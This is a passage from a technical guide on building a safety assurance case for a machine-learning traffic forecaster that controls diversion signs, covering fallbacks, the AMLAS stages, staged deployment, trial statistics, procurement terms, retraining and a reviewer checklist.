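A fallback that is safe at one junction can cause harm if many junctions switch to it at once. Suppose a city uses the same forecaster at 60 junctions, and a snowstorm hits during the evening rush. The monitor that compares live data with training data flags the whole city, and all 60 junctions switch to fixed timings designed for dry roads.

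If each junction now lets through 2 fewer vehicles a minute than arrive, the city gains 120 queuing vehicles a minute, or 3,600 in half an hour. The roads between junctions hold 40 vehicles each, so they fill after 20 minutes. Queues then block the junctions behind them, which let through even fewer vehicles. Ambulances and snowploughs have to use the same roads. At a single junction, the same shortfall would leave 60 vehicles queuing after half an hour, and drivers could go around them.

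An attacker could cause this deliberately by feeding in false readings strange enough to set off the monitors. This is easier than the attacks that Zhang tested because the readings would not need to produce a believable forecast, and a more sensitive monitor makes it even easier.

The city can reduce the risk by letting each corridor enter fallback separately and by preparing fixed timings for snow. Signals with working local detectors could adjust their own greens as vehicles arrive, without a forecast. The city could also stagger the change, but every junction would have to switch within 10 minutes, the longest it may keep its last trusted plan. Switching five junctions every 2 minutes would take 22 minutes to reach the last group, while switching 12 at a time would take 8.

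The closed-loop simulation should test what happens when every junction loses its forecasts during the busiest hour of a storm. If queues block emergency routes in the simulation, the city needs a better fallback before it uses forecasts to control that many signals.

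## Building the assurance case and deciding whether to deploy

The illustrative centre now has a hazard table, numerical limits, test results, monitors and a fallback plan. Its managers still have to decide whether the diversion sign may change without an operator's approval. An assurance case connects this material to that decision.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that someone could show to be false, such as "the sign goes blank within 15 minutes of a detector fault". *Evidence* is a record relevant to the claim, such as a test log. The *argument* explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Without the argument, a reviewer has to guess which hazard each test report addresses.

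Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the notation. Engineers break the top claim into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Other symbols record the context, the assumptions and the reasons for each step, and one marks claims that nobody has supported yet. The context is essential because a safety claim holds only for the system and setting it specifies, so evidence about a motorway section with five detectors does not support a claim about a road with two.

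### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building such a case for a machine-learning component. It supplies argument patterns, which are templates that engineers fill in with local details. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages:

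1. **Scoping.** The centre decides which part of each safety requirement the forecaster must meet and which part it leaves to operators, the closure list or the queue detector. The requirement does not mention a model or a metric yet. An example is "the sign must not divert drivers from a clear motorway".
2. **Requirements.** Engineers turn that into something measurable, such as a forecast of 6 minutes or less whenever the true time is 5.5 or less. AMLAS always asks for both performance and robustness, and its examples of robustness include flooded roads and sensor failure. Expert review or simulation then checks that a forecaster meeting the numbers would keep the road safe.
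3. **Data.** The centre specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the records must be. It keeps separate sets for development, the developers' own tests and final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train and test candidate models and justify their choices, for instance why they preferred a graph network to a linear model.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on records that played no part in its training.
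6. **Deployment.** The centre tests the forecaster inside the whole system. It logs the wrong inputs and outputs that it expects, and shows that the system would notice them and respond acceptably.

The stages repeat. If verification shows that the forecaster fails in snow, the centre may have to collect more winter records or reconsider the requirement. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and keeps this loop. That version would suit a learned signal controller better than a forecaster.

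AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so it does not determine how many false diversions the centre should accept. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving that risk level from the performance of an existing system, from standards or from the views of people who know the setting. Their guidance is also mainly for classification, where an output is right or wrong. A forecaster predicts numbers, so the centre has to define which errors are dangerous. Paterson and colleagues list precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

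### One branch for the illustrative centre

Operators who posted diversions by hand made about one serious mistake a year. The centre uses that record to define "acceptably rare" as fewer than one false diversion per 10,000 hours (about 14 months). A false diversion counts if the true motorway time is 5.5 minutes or less and the message stays up for more than 15 minutes.

| Part of the case | Content |
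|---|---|
| Top claim | False diversions caused by detector loss are acceptably rare |
| Context | One motorway section with five detectors, one named model version, automatic control of one sign |
| Claim A | With one detector missing, wrong forecasts start a diversion less than once in 1,000 hours |
| Evidence for A | Two years of records replayed with each detector removed in turn |
| Claim B | With two or more missing, the sign software ignores the forecast |
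| Evidence for B | Tests of all 26 combinations on the installed system |
| Claim C | When a false diversion does start, the 15-minute expiry rule fails to end it less than one time in ten |
| Evidence for C | 29 fault tests on the installed sign, all passed |
| Assumptions | Each detector is out of service at most 4% of the time; outages are independent; probe data do not depend on the detectors |
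| Doubt | Software between the roadside and the forecaster may hide a missing detector |

Claims A and C together give the target, since one in 1,000 hours multiplied by one in ten is one in 10,000. To check claim A, the centre first works out how often exactly one of the five detectors is missing:

5 × 0.04 × 0.96⁴ = 17 percent of the time

In 1,000 hours that is 170 hours, or 2,040 forecasts, so fewer than one forecast in 2,040 may start a false diversion. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 6,100 independent cases without a failure. Successive forecasts overlap, so the centre counts only one case every two hours, which gives 8,760 cases in two years. Even this overstates the number of independent cases, because a storm can affect many consecutive ones.

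Paterson and colleagues use similar reasoning for a road-sign recogniser. They find the density of fog at which it stops meeting its requirement, then compare that with the fog expected in use. The centre compares its outage log with the number of missing detectors the system can tolerate.

The doubt in the last row could defeat the branch. Suppose a cut cable disconnects two neighbouring detectors at the end of the rush hour, when both read 20 mph. A communications server fills the gap with estimates based on the last half-hour, and these vary enough to pass the repetition check, so the sign software counts five working detectors. Traffic recovers to 60 mph, but the forecaster still predicts 20 mph on two of the five miles. The predicted travel time is therefore 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 minutes, and the sign diverts drivers. The expiry rule should end the diversion unless probe data confirm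 the slowdown, but the probe data will wrongly confirm it if their supplier fills gaps from the same detector feed.

A single cable fault would then defeat claims B and C together. More replay tests would not reveal this, because a replay removes readings after the server has handled them. While an operator controls the sign, the centre has to disconnect the cable at the roadside and check that the software counts two missing detectors. It also has to find out where the probe data come from. Until it has done both, the branch stays open and the sign needs an operator's approval.

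### What has been proposed for transport

The US Department of Transportation has published two white papers on AI assurance. *An Overview of AI Assurance for Transportation* (2024) divides the work into assurance during design, assurance during operation, and contingency management for failures that neither can handle. Its examples of earlier work come from aviation. The later paper, by Yu and colleagues, adds that risk can be reduced by simplifying the task to make failures less likely, or by giving the AI less responsibility to limit the harm they do. Both papers are short introductions, and neither works through an assurance case for a traffic forecaster.

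A more detailed federal framework is still in preparation. *Get AI-Ready*, a page from the department's Intelligent Transportation Systems Joint Program Office (ITS JPO), describes a framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation that is meant to give state and local agencies common definitions, documents and acceptance criteria. The page still marked those resources as "coming soon" on 25 August 2026, so an agency buying a forecaster now has to write its own criteria.

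ITS America's *A Guide to Practical Next Steps for AI Implementation* (2025) describes five levels of maturity, from exploring AI's potential, through pilots, to deployment and continuous improvement. It also recommends a governance group with its own time and budget. The levels describe an organisation rather than its models, so an agency at the fourth level could still run an unsafe forecasting model.

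ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international report on functional safety and AI, deals more directly with engineering. It distinguishes AI used inside a safety function (one whose failure can directly lead to injury or damage) from conventional safety functions placed around equipment that AI controls. The centre should prefer the second arrangement, with its queue detector and signal malfunction monitors working independently of the forecaster. As a technical report, TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements to certify against.

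Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is the practice of deploying, monitoring and updating models through controlled, repeatable steps. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller et al., 2026) reviews its use in transport, including traffic lights and road diversions. MLOps can produce much of the evidence that an assurance case needs, such as a record of which model version ran on which day. But an agency could follow every step and still deploy a model with the wrong safety limit.

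Dynamic probabilistic assurance recalculates risk during operation. Arshadizadeh and colleagues feed the output of their alarm for unusual data into a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects whose probabilities change as evidence arrives. The network also takes in vehicle speed, spacing and sensor quality, and selects one of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the learned component.

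The centre could apply the same idea to its forecasts. Suppose 2 percent of forecasts are seriously wrong, and an alarm flags 80 percent of those but also 5 percent of sound ones. After an alarm, the probability that the forecast is wrong is

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 25 percent

If a second alarm flags 70 percent of wrong forecasts and 2 percent of sound ones, the probability that a forecast is wrong rises to 92 percent when both alarms go off. This figure again assumes that the alarms err independently, so the network has to include common causes of error, such as heavy rain.

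| Proposal | What it provides | Where people have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Stages and argument patterns | Vehicles, medicine, aerospace and wildfire alerts |
| DOT white papers | Outline of assurance and risk management | On paper |
| DOT test and evaluation framework | Definitions and acceptance criteria, in preparation | Not yet available |
| ITS America's 2025 guide | Maturity levels for agencies | Organisations, not individual models |
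| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI and safety functions | On paper |
| MLOps | Versioning, monitoring and retraining | Transport services, but not as a safety case |
| Dynamic probabilistic assurance | Risk estimates during operation | A simulated line of automated vehicles |

Nobody appears to have published a complete assurance case for a traffic forecaster. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) includes an example on trajectory prediction in the Baidu Apollo driving system, but this concerns the movements of road users around one vehicle. Paterson and colleagues' wildfire alert system is a better model for the centre's incident alerts, because its assurance case focuses on the same two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), on emergency braking, gives an idea of the effort involved, since AMLAS calls for 34 items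 of evidence.

### Four stages of deployment

The centre increases the forecaster's authority in steps and writes down the conditions for each step before it begins.

| Stage | What the forecast may do | Conditions for advancing | Conditions for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Nothing; software records what the sign would have shown | 12 months covering every season; all limits met, with crashes, storms and closures scored separately | Return to development if a limit fails twice for the same reason |
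| Advice to operators | Propose a diversion | 6 months; operators reject most planted errors in the training simulator; no open doubts about automatic control | Hide the proposals if operators approve nearly all of them within seconds |
| Limited automatic control | Change one sign on weekdays from 6 am to 8 pm, with an operator on duty | 12 months without a false diversion lasting over 15 minutes; queues within limits on both roads | Return to advice after one such diversion or one failure of the fallback |
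| Wider use | Add nights or another corridor, one at a time | A separate branch of the case for each addition | Withdraw the corridor, or every corridor that shares the cause |

Limited automatic control uses both of the DOT's methods for reducing risk. Operating only in weekday traffic simplifies the task, and controlling a single sign limits the harm.

*Shadow operation* means running a forecaster on live data without letting its output affect traffic. It tests the real data feeds, delays and computers, which a replay cannot do. It does not show how drivers would respond to the sign, so the centre still needs the closed-loop simulation. Operators' own diversions affect the live data, so the centre should mark those periods and score them separately.

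In the advice stage, operators stop some of the forecaster's mistakes. If the forecaster proposes ten false diversions and operators reject nine, drivers see one, but automatic control would have posted all ten. The centre therefore has to count the forecaster's proposals as well as the messages posted. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example of this stage, a six-month hospital trial in which clinicians see the software's diagnosis of retinal disease but make the decision themselves.

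A centre does not have to go beyond advice, which may bring most of the benefit at much lower risk if operators have time to check the cameras. At every stage, the operator on shift needs the authority to withdraw the forecaster without asking a manager, but restoring it should require a manager's agreement.

### How much a trial can show

Twelve months without a serious false diversion is weaker evidence than it sounds. If serious failures happen at a constant rate of one per 10,000 hours, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

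e^(−T/10,000)

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one per 10,000 hours, the trial must be long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a failure. This gives T = 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30,000 failure-free hours. The trial would take 3.4 years if it ran day and night, or more than eight years if the centre counted only weekdays from 6 am to 8 pm. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 hours.

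| Failure-free operation | Failure rate it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Below one a month |
| 12 months | Below one in 4 months |
| 3.4 years | Below one in 14 months |

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay constant and that someone notices every failure. Over 3.4 years the road, the drivers and probably the model will change. Ten similar corridors could provide 30,000 hours in about four months, but those months might not include a winter, and one storm or software fault could affect all ten at once.

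Splitting the claim, as the centre's branch does, is more practical. About 3,000 failure-free hours, or four months, would support a claim of fewer than one false start in 1,000 hours. Passing all 29 tests of the expiry rule would support a failure rate below one in ten. Multiplying the two bounds gives the target, though the joint confidence may be only 90 percent because either bound could be wrong. The shorter test period depends on the expiry rule working when the forecast fails, and the cut cable shows how it might not. Four months also leave out most seasons, so the centre keeps its 12-month stages.

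### Buying a model that the agency cannot inspect

The DOT's first white paper lists limited access to industry's models and data as a problem for government. An agency that buys a closed forecaster can still carry out the AMLAS stages of scoping, requirements, verification and deployment itself, but it cannot see the data and learning stages, so the contract has to provide a substitute for that access. ITS JPO advises agencies to set performance metrics and accountability before choosing a supplier, and to ask how suppliers will prove through testing that their systems meet safety limits.

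Besides the numerical limits and the tests for them, the centre's contract requires the supplier to:

- let the centre run altered inputs, such as missing or stuck detectors, through the exact version it will deploy;
- state which roads and dates the training data cover, how the software fills gaps, and which failures the supplier already knows about;
- attach a version number to every forecast, give 30 days' notice of any change, and keep the previous version available;
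- give the centre ownership of its inputs, forecasts and logs, including after the contract ends;
- show confidential material to an independent reviewer who agrees not to disclose it;
- help investigate a serious incident within one working day, and accept that the centre may switch the forecaster off at any time without penalty.

A supplier may refuse some of these terms to protect its trade secrets. The centre should then mark the affected claims as unsupported and either keep the forecast advisory only or rely on protections that work whatever the model does. A certificate from the supplier is an adequate substitute only if the centre can see what the certifier tested. Small agencies may need help to negotiate such terms. The flyer for FHWA's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence*, launched in 2026, lists procurement resources among those its members will help shape.

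### Retraining, drift and incidents

Retraining changes the system that the evidence describes. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. How much of the case reopens depends on the change:

| Change | What the centre repeats |
|---|---|
| Same design, newer training data | Data checks and all replay and fault tests, then two weeks in shadow operation |
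| New model design | Everything from the data stage onwards, including the full shadow period |
| Moved detector or new data supplier | Checks on missing data and on whether sources are independent |
| New diversion threshold | Error limits and closed-loop simulation |
| New junction or long-term roadworks | Hazard table, context and all affected claims |

A lower average error is not enough to approve a new version. If retraining lowers the corridor error from 3.0 to 2.8 mph but the new model fails four stuck-detector tests that the old one passed, the centre should reject it. Cinà and colleagues include "non-regressiveness" among the technical measures that operators need to monitor. For the centre, this means keeping every case that has caused a failure and testing each new version on all of them.

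Strictly, each new version also restarts the 30,000-hour count. With monthly retraining, the centre would use about 41 versions in 3.4 years and never collect enough hours on any of them. It therefore retrains twice a year unless traffic changes sharply. It also relies more on protections that retraining does not change, such as the expiry rule, because the evidence for them stays valid longer.

The case can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes attaching a safety performance indicator to individual parts of a case, an approach already in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. The centre's branch assumes that each detector is out of service at most 4 percent of the time, so its indicator is the outage rate. If that rate doubles to 8 percent, exactly one detector is missing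 29 percent of the time instead of 17, and claim A no longer has enough supporting cases. Two or more are missing 5.4 percent of the time instead of 1.5, so the sign also loses its forecast more often. Each month the centre checks the outage rate, the corridor error in free-flowing and congested traffic, and the share of drivers who follow the sign.

Incident records show whether the hazard table was complete. In an AMLAS case for software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use revealed a hazard the designers had missed, in which a correct cancer finding came with an incompletely marked tissue map. The team then re-examined the hazard analysis. The traffic equivalent might be a forecast that correctly predicts a jam but gives the wrong location for its end.

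The centre already logs forecasts, inputs and actions, and for each incident it adds the model version, any filled-in values and the alarms. It does the same when an operator stops a false diversion in time, because these near misses will be far more common than injuries. It also notes in each record which claim in the assurance case the event supports or weakens.

### The criticism that assurance cases confirm what their authors believe

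An engineer who has to show that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, criticizes safety cases for this reason and argues that engineers should instead look for ways the system is unsafe. Critics often cite the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that killed 14 people in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case missed serious dangers and was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was already safe.

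Supporters of assurance cases reply that independent people should verify the claims, as AMLAS requires for its test stage. These reviewers need access to the system, money for separate tests and the power to stop deployment, because formal independence is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised.

Another reply is to write the counter-arguments into the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for "argument defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. The hidden cable fault is an example. A defeater helps only if the case's writers answer it with a test or a design change. Otherwise, they could list weak objections and dismiss each in a sentence. The centre pays its reviewer to find defeaters and records how it resolved each one.

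*LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models to detect defects in assurance cases and suggest corrections. This could reveal a claim that has no evidence, but someone still has to carry out physical tests, such as disconnecting a cable at the roadside.

Given this criticism, a well-written case should not count as evidence of safety in itself. The criticism is a weaker reason to abandon assurance cases, because a folder of favourable test results invites the same bias and makes missing evidence harder to see. The centre can measure how well its review works by planting ten errors in a copy of the case, such as a test on the wrong model version. If the reviewer finds only six, the review has probably missed errors in the real case too.

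### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer asks to see the record behind each answer. A "no" or "not known" keeps the forecaster at its current stage.

1. Does the case name one use, one level of authority, one set of roads and one model version?
2. Can the reviewer trace every hazard to a numerical limit, a test and a protection?
3. Did the centre set the limits before it saw the test results?
4. Do the scores cover the corridor behind each decision, with crashes, storms and closures reported separately?
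5. Did the tests include clustered outages, stuck detectors and false data aimed at the decision itself?
6. Did the simulation let drivers respond, and did it measure queues on the road that receives the diverted traffic?
7. Has someone disconnected real equipment to check that the software notices?
8. Does each protection still work when the forecaster's data are wrong?
9. Has the centre tested the fallback in heavy traffic, with every affected site switching at once?
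10. How many failure-free hours or independent cases support each claimed rate, and what has changed since the centre collected them?
11. Does the contract let the centre test, log, refuse and switch off each version?
12. Which changes reopen the case, and who checks for them each month?
13. What is the strongest remaining reason to think the top claim is false, and which test would settle it?
14. Who can withdraw the forecaster at 3 am, and when did that person last practise doing it?
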